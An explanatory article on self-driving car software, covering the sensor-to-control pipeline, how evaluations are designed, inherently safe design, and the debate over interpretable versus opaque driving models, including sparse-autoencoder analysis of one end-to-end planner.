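# Inherently safe design for self-driving cars: interpretable models and data-driven robustness

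## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into driving

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, sets out the common scale for these vehicles. Its six levels run from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation) and are defined by the roles of the human and the system. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even when not steering and with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education chart. At Level 3 the car drives but can request that the person take over. At Level 4 it makes no such request, but it drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads,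 speeds, weather and other conditions its makers intend it for. Because the levels describe intended roles, SAE still counts someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control as the driver.

Driverless cars already carry the public. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo had opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities. A driverless system has to handle its own mistakes safely, whereas an attentive human can catch some of the mistakes a driver-assistance system makes.

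### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car on a city street might come up behind a cyclist who is riding in the bike lane beside it, with a delivery van parked across the bike lane ahead. The cyclist will probably swing out to get past the van. Waymo (2019) described a similar real case, in which its car predicted that a rider would leave the bike lane to get around a parked trailer.

Three types of sensor record the scene. Cameras capture colour and fine visual detail, such as the van's hazard lights or the rider's outstretched arm. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of individual points; Waymo (2021) put its range at up to 300 metres in any lighting. Radar uses radio waves to measure how fast things are moving, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar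 units and 6 radar units with overlapping fields of view (Waymo, 2024). The sensors output only pixels, points and speeds, with nothing yet identified as a cyclist.

Perception is the part of the system that turns those readings into a description of the road and the objects on it. It combines data from the sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion, partly because one sensor can correct another. For instance, a camera may detect a stop sign that is really a picture on the back of a bus, and lidar can reveal the flat surface behind it. In the cyclist scene, perception might pass on a bicycle with a rider, 25 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second; a stationary van; a lane boundary; and an oncoming car. It can also mark areas the sensors cannot reach, such as the space in front of the van, where someone could be standing.

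The prediction system uses this list to estimate what each road user will do next, usually producing several possible paths for each (Waymo, 2020). Here, it may assign a 70% probability to the rider swinging out and 30% to the rider braking behind the van.

The planner then chooses the path and speed that the car will follow. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide the work into three tasks. Route planning finds the way from start to destination, and has long been a commercial technology. Behaviour planning decides on a manoeuvre, such as following, yielding or changing lane. Trajectory planning works out where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds, and engineers often write it as an optimisation problem:

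minimise Σ J(xᵢ, uᵢ) + J(x_N), subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and xᵢ ∈ Ω_free

In this formula, x is the state of the car (such as its position and speed), u is the steering and acceleration, and J is a penalty that can include factors such as lost time and discomfort. The function f describes how the car responds to its controls, and Ω_free is the space in which it hits nothing. In the cyclist example, the solution might be to slow down and stay behind until the rider has passed the van. According to Waymo's *Safely sharing road with cyclists* (2016), the company's early cars had a rule to slow down or move over when a parked car had a door open near a cyclist.

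The last stage, control, converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times per second with new sensor data.

### Modular systems and end-to-end models

A car built this way is a modular system, in which separate parts handle perception, prediction and planning, with defined outputs between them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two advantages of this design: each part has a clear technical objective, and failures are relatively easy to trace. If the car crowds the cyclist, engineers can check whether perception missed the bicycle, prediction guessed the wrong path or the planner left too little room. The weakness is that information can be lost between parts. If the perception module outputs only "bicycle, 5 metres per second", later stages cannot use the rider's glance over the shoulder.

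An end-to-end model avoids this by learning the whole task, from sensor data to a planned path or control commands. Early versions computed steering directly from camera images. Most current ones keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space or a set of detected objects, and training adjusts all of it to improve the driving. But when such a model fails, it may be hard to tell which internal component was responsible.

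Companies have moved towards larger learned models, but their designs still differ. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. The article also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives this some support, describing a model that the company trains end to end but that still produces objects and road elements in a structured form. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows camera, lidar and radar data entering one shared encoder, with predictions about other road users and driving actions as the final outputs.

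An interpretable model is one whose actual decision rule a person can read and follow. A modular system may well consist of several neural networks, none of which meets that standard. Waymo, for example, was already using machine learning in every major part of its software by 2021. People can inspect the data passed between the modules, which is useful but does not reveal the decision rule inside each one.

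Most learned planners are trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, engineers train the model on recorded driving to do what the human driver did in a given situation. Recordings are plentiful, which makes the method easy to scale, but they contain few examples of a driver recovering from a bad position. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for results such as progress and a penalty for others such as collisions. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning has been less dominant than imitation learning in end-to-end driving, and judge it most useful as a supplement to imitation learning, for teaching interaction and recovery.

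### Risk and empirical risk

Any training method needs a quantity to reduce. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, begin with the standard choice, which is risk, or expected cost:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

X stands for the input, such as the rider's position and speed, and Y for what actually happens. The model h produces a forecast h(X), and the loss L puts a cost on the gap between forecast and outcome. E denotes the average over all situations that could arise, weighted by how probable each one is. Since nobody knows those probabilities, training works with the empirical risk, the average loss over m recorded examples:

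R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model can have a low average error and still fail severely in rare cases. Suppose two models forecast how far to the side a cyclist will be in two seconds, and the loss is the squared error. Over 10,000 recordings, model A is wrong by 0.1 metres in 9,990 and by 1.5 metres in the ten where the rider swerved around an opening van door. Model B is wrong by 0.12 metres every time. The empirical risk is about 0.012 for A and 0.014 for B, so training would select A, even though it fails badly in the ten cases where a wrong forecast could make the car hit the rider.

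The loss function is part of the problem because it measures errors in metres and doesn't account for injuries. Engineers can change that by penalizing large errors near people much more heavily, and in this example B would then score better. But no loss function helps with a swerve that never appears in the recordings. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that an average describes a very large number of cases, while a system in use meets a limited number, where its actual losses can be much higher than expected. They therefore define safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the epistemic uncertainty about them.

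### What a model does not know

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could in principle remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the situation itself. Both are present behind the van. Even with a million recordings of similar riders, the planner may still face a 70% chance that this one swings out and a 30% chance that he or she brakes. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because the recordings make the percentages more accurate but don't determine what the rider will do. If the rider is on a cargo tricycle and the training data contain none, the model has little basis for the percentages themselves. That uncertainty is epistemic, and recordings of cargo tricycles would reduce it.

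Epistemic uncertainty often comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. For example, a model trained on wide, dry streets may be used on narrow, snowy ones, where cyclists ride further from the kerb. Epistemic uncertainty can also arise without any shift, where the training data are very sparse. The model still produces an output in these cases, but Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the output depends on assumptions built into the type of model and hardly at all on evidence.

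Driving has many such thin regions. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as a van with its loading ramp down, a rider carrying a ladder, or a police officer waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. A fleet that drives enough miles will meet some of them every day. Hand-written rules don't necessarily solve this problem because, as Hu and colleagues note, the people who write them cannot prepare for every situation either.

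A learned planner can also create a distribution shift by itself. Recordings of human driving mostly show a car in the middle of the lane. If the planner lets the car drift half a metre towards the cyclist, the car is in a position that the recordings rarely cover. The planner's next decision is then likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A test's design determines whether it reveals this problem. An open-loop test compares a planned path with recorded driving, so the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in simulation, and later events depend on its actions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares simple replay to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car.

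Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how far open-loop and closed-loop scores can diverge. They tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving that scores them from 0 to 100. Their small neural network, PDM-Open, received only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it could not react to a cyclist or any other road user. It scored 86 in the open-loop test, higher than much more elaborate planners, but 54 in the closed-loop test with reacting traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, scored 38 in the open-loop test and 77 in the closed-loop test.

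One example illustrates both results. The old formula stayed safely on the road but chose a different lane from the human driver, so the open-loop test counted a large error. The network followed the human's lane closely at first, but its small mistakes compounded until it left the road. Similarly, a planner that waits behind the cyclist would lose open-loop points if the recorded driver had moved over and passed with plenty of room, although either choice is safe.

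More recent planners show a similar pattern. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven methods and found no significant correlation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36). The method with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. Seven methods is a small sample, and the result does not apply to every open-loop test. In the same study, a newer open-loop score that checks for collisions, leaving the drivable area and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving score across eight methods.

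Closed-loop scores are also imperfect measures of safety. In the same comparison, the planner with the best open-loop safety scores came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. This type of driving score combines safety with getting there on time. The simulated traffic may also behave unrealistically, a limitation that *DriveE2E* (2025) lists for typical closed-loop tests. nuPlan gives planners perfect information about surrounding objects, so its scores don't reflect the errors a real perception system would make, such as missing a cyclist.

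### Two ways to make the car safer

A learned driver that performs well on average may still fail badly in a rare case, and there are broadly two ways to respond. One is to make its rules readable, so that people can find and remove a dangerous rule before it causes harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh connect this with inherently safe design, one of four engineering strategies for safety, which removes a hazard from a system instead of controlling it. The other is to accept an opaque model and try to make it robust, with more driving data to cover rare cases and more sensors to reduce what the car misses. The industry disagrees about how far more data and sensing can make up for people being unable to read how the car drives. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported hopes that more data and smarter models would provide a quick route to driverless cars, and quoted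 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, who said that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI.

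## Inherently safe design and the argument for interpretable models

Inherently safe design began as an idea about chemical plants. In 1974 a leak at Flixborough, England, caused one of the industry's worst vapour cloud explosions. Three years later Trevor Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers usually identified the hazards in a plant and then added protective equipment to control them. Kletz asked whether the plant needed so much dangerous material.

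Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, traced much of the danger at the Flixborough plant to the amount of flammable liquid it held. Only a small share of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant kept recycling the rest and held a large quantity of it hot and under pressure. Designers can avoid such a hazard by using less of the material, replacing it with a safer one, such as one that does not burn, using it in a milder form, or leaving out the operation that creates the danger. They can also limit the energy available. Kletz did not regard fire insulation as inherently safe, even though it works without anyone switching it on, because it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back.

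Dennis Hendershot, writing in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2012), gives the profession's definition of a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to cause harm. A design is therefore inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. Some hazards can't be designed out because the dangerous property is the useful one, such as the flammability of petrol.

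### Four engineering strategies

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four strategies. Inherently safe design excludes the hazard, as when builders fill an airship with helium instead of hydrogen. Keeping the hydrogen and adding equipment to stop it igniting would only control the hazard. A safety reserve is a margin between what a system is expected to face and what it can withstand, as when a bridge can carry twice its maximum expected load. Safe fail means the system stays safe when it fails in its task. For instance, a dead man's switch stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and warning signs.

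These strategies make most sense where nobody can calculate the danger reliably. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The estimated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Engineers have to protect people against this kind of uncertainty as well as against risk, where the probabilities are known.

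### From airships to machine learning

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the four strategies to learned models. He argued that they matter for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a mistake can seriously harm someone and the training data may not represent the cases the model will be used on. Average performance is enough for choosing the top story on a news site. He and Homa Alemzadeh then extended the analysis to physical systems, including surgical robots and self-driving cars.

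A safety reserve becomes a margin against unknown conditions. Let θ stand for something the designers don't know, such as whether the streets will be dry or snowy. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk that any model could achieve there. The designers choose h to minimise the worst shortfall:

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Suppose the best achievable risk is 1 on dry streets and 4 on snowy ones. Planner A has risks of 1 and 9, and planner B has risks of 2 and 5. If nine streets in ten are dry, A has the lower average risk (1.8 against 2.3). But this method selects B, because B's risk is never more than 1 above the best achievable, while A's is 5 above it on snowy streets.

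A safe fail model can decline to answer when it isn't confident and pass the case to a person. The usual measure of confidence is the input's distance from the boundary between two answers, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this measure is unreliable where there are no training examples. Their procedural safeguards include opening the training data to public audit.

These papers describe two forms of inherently safe design, which are insisting on interpretable models and excluding inputs that are not causally related to the outcome. For example, a driving model whose input includes the brake light on the car's own dashboard may learn to brake because the light is on. Both forms are justified by the same concern that training data contain accidental patterns, which a complex model may use to score well and then fail when conditions change. People can remove such patterns if they can see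 them.

Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from IBM, where Varshney's team was predicting which employees would resign. The team insisted on readable rules, and by reading them found that some depended on contract terms that required staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the historical data but would not hold in future.

Both papers accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate on standard tests, but argue that it is still safer because it has lower epistemic uncertainty, which is part of what they mean by safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh also rule out post hoc explanation as a route to inherently safe design, because an explanation produced for an opaque model after training is not the rule the model uses. They knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design, such as one based on interpretable models. The protections they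 found were forms of safe fail, such as returning control to the driver when the system detected a fault or had low confidence. In 2019, Mohseni and colleagues still considered inherently safe AI far off.

### Rudin and her critics

The best-known criticism of post hoc explanation is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

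Even an explanation that predicts a model's output correctly may give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an approximation that uses race can match COMPAS's output even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Highlighted images, which show the parts of a photograph a network uses, have a similar weakness. In one case, the highlights for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly identical.

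Her critics mostly accept that explanations are inexact but argue that they can still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely distort things on purpose to understand them. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends understandable explanations even when they are incomplete. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*) argues that approximate explanations can make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together.

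One of Rudin's own examples partly supports her critics. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this, so explanations can evidently help people find some bad patterns.

Much of the critics' case does not apply to driverless cars, however. A doctor can weigh an explanation against the patient's condition before acting, but a planner's decision takes effect within a fraction of a second, usually with nobody checking it. Explanations can still help engineers look for faults between drives, but they cannot show that no fault remains, because the model may handle an unusual situation badly even when the explanation makes it look harmless. *On the Safety of Interpretable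 Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) identifies this gap between explanation and behaviour as the central point in the argument for interpretable models.

### Four premises

The case for readable models as inherently safe design depends on four premises:

1. Harm comes from patterns that a model has learned and that fail on the road.
2. People can find these patterns in a readable model.
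3. Engineers can remove what people find.
4. The readable model still drives well enough.

Many crashes could have causes other than a learned pattern that stops working. Varshney and Alemzadeh list noisy sensors, the limits of computer vision and unexpected changes on the road. A planner with an excellent rule for cyclists can still hit one that the cameras and lidar missed. This limits the argument for interpretable models but doesn't refute it, since inherent safety always concerns a particular hazard, and here the hazard is the learned pattern. The strength of the argument depends on how many serious crashes such patterns cause, which Varshney and Alemzadeh do not estimate.

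The most awkward evidence for advocates of interpretable models comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its experiments, 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw how the model weighted each input. Those who saw the weights of a two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But the model greatly overpriced a few odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and in the main experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers suspected information overload. When they added a note pointing out the odd apartments, the difference essentially disappeared.

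The participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, whereas engineers would have more time and better tools to review a planner's rules before the car drove. Still, the result suggests that people can miss an error even when it is visible. Reviewers probably need help finding the unusual cases.

Wei and colleagues, a group that includes Varshney, offer a way to do that. They call the earlier argument qualitative and try to put numbers on it. Their method compares a model f with a trusted reference model f₀ and finds the input x where the two differ most:

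max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the difference between the two outputs, and C is the set of all conceivable inputs, however unlikely. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. When both outputs come from decision trees, a computer can solve this exactly by comparing every pair of answers, one from each tree, that the same input could reach.

Suppose a learned tree sets the maximum speed for passing a cyclist. With at least 1.5 metres of room, it allows 50 km/h. With less room, it allows 20 km/h if the rider has a light on and 45 km/h if not. A trusted tree allows 50 km/h with enough room and 20 km/h without, regardless of lights. Three pairs of rules, one from each tree, cover overlapping situations, and their speeds differ by 0, 0 and 25 km/h. The search therefore finds the disagreement over passing an unlit rider closely, even if no such rider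 appears in the recordings.

The method needs a reference model that people have good reason to trust. A large difference between the two models is only a reason to investigate, since the newer model may be right. Wei and colleagues also found useful bounds for large collections of trees, which people can't easily read, so the check doesn't always require a readable model, though readability makes it easier. They left methods specific to neural networks to later work.

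Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, object that even small decision trees are harder to understand than they look. In one case from a tic-tac-toe tree with five inputs, two of the inputs are enough to settle the answer. Someone who follows the path through a tree may collect several conditions that make no difference, and in general won't be able to tell which ones. But the paper also reports that, for trees and ordered lists of rules, software can efficiently find a set of conditions that guarantees the answer, none of which can be dropped without losing that guarantee. So people may need software to understand even an interpretable model, although the reasons it gives will be exact, unlike a post hoc approximation.

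If engineers remove an input to get rid of an unwanted pattern, the pattern may come back through another input. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, Varshney and Alemzadeh found that applicants' surnames made predictions slightly more accurate but also revealed religion and caste. Dropping the surname did not guarantee fairness, because other inputs could carry the same information. Likewise, a driving model that can't see the dashboard brake light might still learn to brake whenever the car is already slowing down.

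Engineers can inspect a readable model, retrain it and inspect it again. Rudin describes this kind of cycle in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but reading the results, correcting the data and trying again brought significant improvements. The work never quite ends, because once engineers delete a rule, another rule has to handle the situations it covered.

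A car that uses interpretable models still has to drive well enough. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On data from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that uses more than 130 factors. But her strongest evidence comes from structured data, where each input already has a clear meaning, such as a person's age. She says that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where interpretability is much harder even to define, although she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

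A planner that receives a list of objects with positions and speeds works with structured data, so Rudin's evidence gives some reason to expect an interpretable planner to do well. That evidence is much less relevant to perception, which starts from pixels and laser points. Even planning is a harder case than COMPAS, because each decision the planner makes changes the situation in which it makes the next one.

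*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* presents the opposing case, that readable algorithms cannot model many real problems adequately. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. For cars, this would mean choosing the planner that injures the fewest people. *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (Price, 2025) takes the middle position that people need to understand decisions where procedural justice is at stake, but might give up some understanding for better performance elsewhere, as in many medical systems.

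Varshney would answer that average performance on familiar data is the wrong measure when the danger comes from unfamiliar conditions. This is a good reply to a small difference in test scores, but not if the readable planner also crashes more often on new roads. Only driving tests can show whether it does. Rudin's policy proposal depends on the same comparison, since she would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally good readable one exists.

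### Does a readable model remove a hazard?

Even if all four premises hold, "inherently safe" may be the wrong name for the result. A moving car is dangerous largely because of its kinetic energy, E = ½mv², which depends on its mass m and speed v, not on its software. A two-tonne car has about 770 kilojoules at 100 km/h and about 2 kilojoules at a walking pace of 5 km/h. Under firm braking at 7 m/s², it needs 55 metres to stop from the higher speed and about 14 centimetres from the lower one, not counting any delay before the brakes act.

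Suppose a fast car has a planner whose every rule engineers have read and approved, while an opaque network drives a slow one. The fast car can still kill someone if a tyre bursts or a child runs out 20 metres ahead. The slow car's network may make worse decisions, but each of them can do far less damage. The opaque car is the inherently safer design with respect to collision energy, and limiting the available energy is one of the measures on Kletz's list.

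A two-tonne car capped at walking pace can still crush a person, and on a motorway it would create a new danger for the traffic behind it. A cap set only in software is a control that can fail, whereas a motor that cannot drive the car any faster comes closer to what Kletz meant by inherently safe design. Speed, like the flammability of petrol, is also useful as well as dangerous, and few people would buy a car that never goes faster than they can walk.

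The moving vehicle and its unknown decision rule are separate hazards, and the Flixborough disaster illustrates the difference. Murphy and Ackroyd write in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the main cause was a badly engineered bypass, but that a smaller stock of flammable liquid would have made the consequences much less severe. A bad driving rule starts the accident, as the bypass did, while speed, like the amount of liquid, strongly affects how severe it is.

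Interpretability applies only to the decision rule, and a dangerous rule stays dangerous until engineers remove it, even if they can read it. Reviewing the rule is therefore a procedural safeguard. Excluding a non-causal input is closer to Kletz's idea, since a model cannot respond directly to a dashboard light that it never receives. A chemical engineer might still object that a decision rule is not a physical property and that driving software is control equipment. Varshney can call readable models inherently safe because his definition of safety includes reducing epistemic uncertainty, and a known rule is less uncertain than an unknown one. His claim is reasonable for uncertainty about the rule, but a readable model does not make the car inherently safe.

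### Wrong rules and missing rules

A reviewer reading a model can also find wrong rules more easily than missing ones. If a planner allows 45 km/h past an unlit cyclist, the reviewer can object to the rule, but if the planner has no rule for a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, the reviewer has to think of the officer before noticing the gap. Rudin mentions that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges would see at once if the model were transparent. But they would notice the omission because they already know that seriousness matters.

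Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that an unordered set of rules may not cover every input, and a program can search for the gaps. But such a search would find nothing in a decision tree, which always gives an answer and so puts an unforeseen situation in a branch meant for something else. If perception has no category for an officer directing traffic, searching the planner's inputs will not reveal the problem either. Comparing the model with a trusted one helps only if the trusted one covers the missing case.

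The IBM team also ran into this limit. Its data might include an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, and readable rules could not make up for the lack of similar employees to learn from. The team had a person inspect such rare cases, but there is no time for that in a car travelling at 100 km/h. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that when decisions take milliseconds, the only suitable fallback is something like a dead man's switch, which brings the system to a stop in a reasonable way.

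## What makes a driving model interpretable

Many models that researchers describe as interpretable have no decision rule that a reviewer could read. The word has no agreed definition, and Rudner and Toner noted in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) that researchers also used related terms, such as transparency and verifiability, loosely or interchangeably. In work on self-driving cars, "interpretable" can refer to a decision rule that people can read, readable outputs between opaque parts, a post hoc explanation, or reasoning that a model writes in words alongside its plan. Varshney's and Rudin's arguments concern readable decision rules and do not necessarily apply to the other three.

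### Four things called interpretable

Suppose a car slows down behind a cyclist because a delivery van is blocking the bike lane ahead. If the planner is a short list of rules, an engineer can find the one responsible, such as a limit of 20 km/h when a rider is within 30 metres and something blocks the bike lane. The engineer can also tell what the car would have done without the van. Rudner and Toner give a simpler example, a linear model that predicts salary by multiplying age by one number and years of schooling by another, so anyone can see how much each input counts. The planner's rule can still receive wrong inputs, for example if the perception system reports the rider as a signpost.

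Readable outputs between opaque parts show the engineer what one part passed to the next. These outputs could be a list of objects, such as a bicycle 25 metres ahead, or a road mask, which marks every pixel of the camera picture that shows drivable road. By comparing these with the picture, the engineer can see whether perception missed the rider. But neither shows how the perception network recognised the bicycle or how an opaque planner used the output. Some end-to-end models produce the list or mask as an extra output alongside the path, so the planner may not use it. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that such extra outputs do not identify the internal features that the planner uses.

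A saliency map is a post hoc explanation in the form of a picture. One common method calculates how much the model's output f would change if each pixel xᵢ changed slightly:

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The pixels with the highest values appear brightest. In this scene the rider and the van might light up, so the engineer would see which parts of the picture the output was sensitive to, but not whether the van mattered as an obstacle or because vans in the training data often stood near junctions, where drivers slow down anyway. Rudner and Toner show a map for a network that recognised a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. That is useful to know, but the map doesn't show what would have changed the network's answer.

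*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes further problems with these maps in driving. Lighting and weather affect the whole picture, so a bright patch cannot easily represent them. Some internal features highlight everything except the object they respond to. In one driving model, the structure of the image network also tended to produce high values in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

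Finally, a model may write a sentence such as "slow down because the cyclist may move around the van". This is the easiest of the four to understand, and it includes a reason, which a saliency map lacks. But the sentence can be true of the scene and fit the path even if the model didn't use it to choose that path.

### Interpretable, modular, causal and verifiable

A modular system can consist entirely of opaque networks, while a single small decision tree is interpretable without being modular.

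A readable rule also need not be causal. The rule "if the car ahead has stopped, treat the traffic light as red" is clear, but it relies on a correlation that fails when the car ahead has broken down at a green light. A network could respond only to the light itself, which is the right cause, and still compute its response in a way that nobody can follow.

A model is formally verifiable if a computer can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range. For instance, the property might be that the planner never chooses more than 20 km/h within 1.5 metres of a bicycle. Such a proof requires exact definitions, but it doesn't require a person to understand the model. The rule "slow down near children" is easy to read, but nobody can verify it until someone defines "slow", "near" and how the system identifies a child. A proof also covers only the stated property and, in the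 bicycle example, assumes that the perception system detects the bicycle correctly.

An ordered list of a million if-then rules is hard to classify as interpretable or not. Each decision is easy to trace, because after a crash an engineer can look up the first rule that matched the situation and read it in seconds. Reading the whole list at ten seconds per rule would take about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The engineer still would not understand the list, because rule 900,000 applies only where none of the 899,999 rules before it does. Yet a computer could quickly search the list for any rule that allows high speed close to a bicycle.

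The list is therefore interpretable one decision at a time but not as a whole, and is easier to verify than to read. Reading one decision may be enough for an investigator, but inherently safe design requires engineers to find a bad rule before the car meets a situation where it applies. A million readable rules would give them little protection without software to pick out the suspicious ones.

Rudner and Toner point out that "black box" is not quite the right term for a neural network, because researchers can look at every number in it and understand the calculations. The difficulty, besides the network's size, is connecting those millions or billions of numbers to concepts such as "cyclist" or "red light". Each entry in the rule list, by contrast, at least mentions things that a person recognises.

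### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for recognisable concepts inside a finished network. As the network processes a scene, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One activation rarely has a single meaning. It might rise for red lights, wet roads and white vans, because a network can store more features than it has numbers in a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them:

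1. Engineers run the driving model on many scenes and record the activations, x, from one layer.
2. An encoder converts x into a list of feature strengths, z. It keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero: z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k)). W_enc is a table of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that are left: x̂ = W_dec z.
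4. Training adjusts both tables of weights to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².
5. People look at the scenes in which each feature is strongest and try to give it a name.
6. To test whether the feature affects driving, engineers raise it or set it to zero, decode the result, and pass the altered activations to the rest of the driving model.

The autoencoder can separate features because only a limited number can be active at once. Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has learned features for a cyclist (1, 0), a red light (0, 1) and a van (0.7, 0.7). A scene that produces the activations (0.7, 0.7) could contain a cyclist and a red light, each at 70% strength, or a van at full strength. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder must represent the scene as a van. This is a reasonable guess about how the network stores information, but it can be wrong. The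 reconstruction is also never perfect, so a driving model may drive differently once engineers insert the autoencoder into it.

### What features reveal about one planner

Gagvani and colleagues built a small end-to-end model to study in this way. It takes an image from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the intended direction (left, right or straight on). It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each would be from the path a human driver took, and selects the one with the lowest estimate. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that combine all three inputs.

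Features that tended to be active together formed four groups. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active group, they recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, even though they had not used intent to form the groups. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Route intent is one of the model's inputs, so the result shows that this information reaches the last layer in a form that people can pick out. That is a fair test of the autoencoder, but it does not show that the model understands the road.

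A better test of that is how much the features depend on the camera. The researchers ran 9,000 images through the model, each with three route intents and two motion histories, and calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The image alone explained 14.3%. Another 18.5% came from interactions, where the image's effect depended on the intent, the motion history or both. About two-thirds had nothing to do with the image. These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each input, but they are still a reason to ask whether the planner relies too much on what the car was already doing. Open-loop tests can reward this, as PDM-Open's high score showed.

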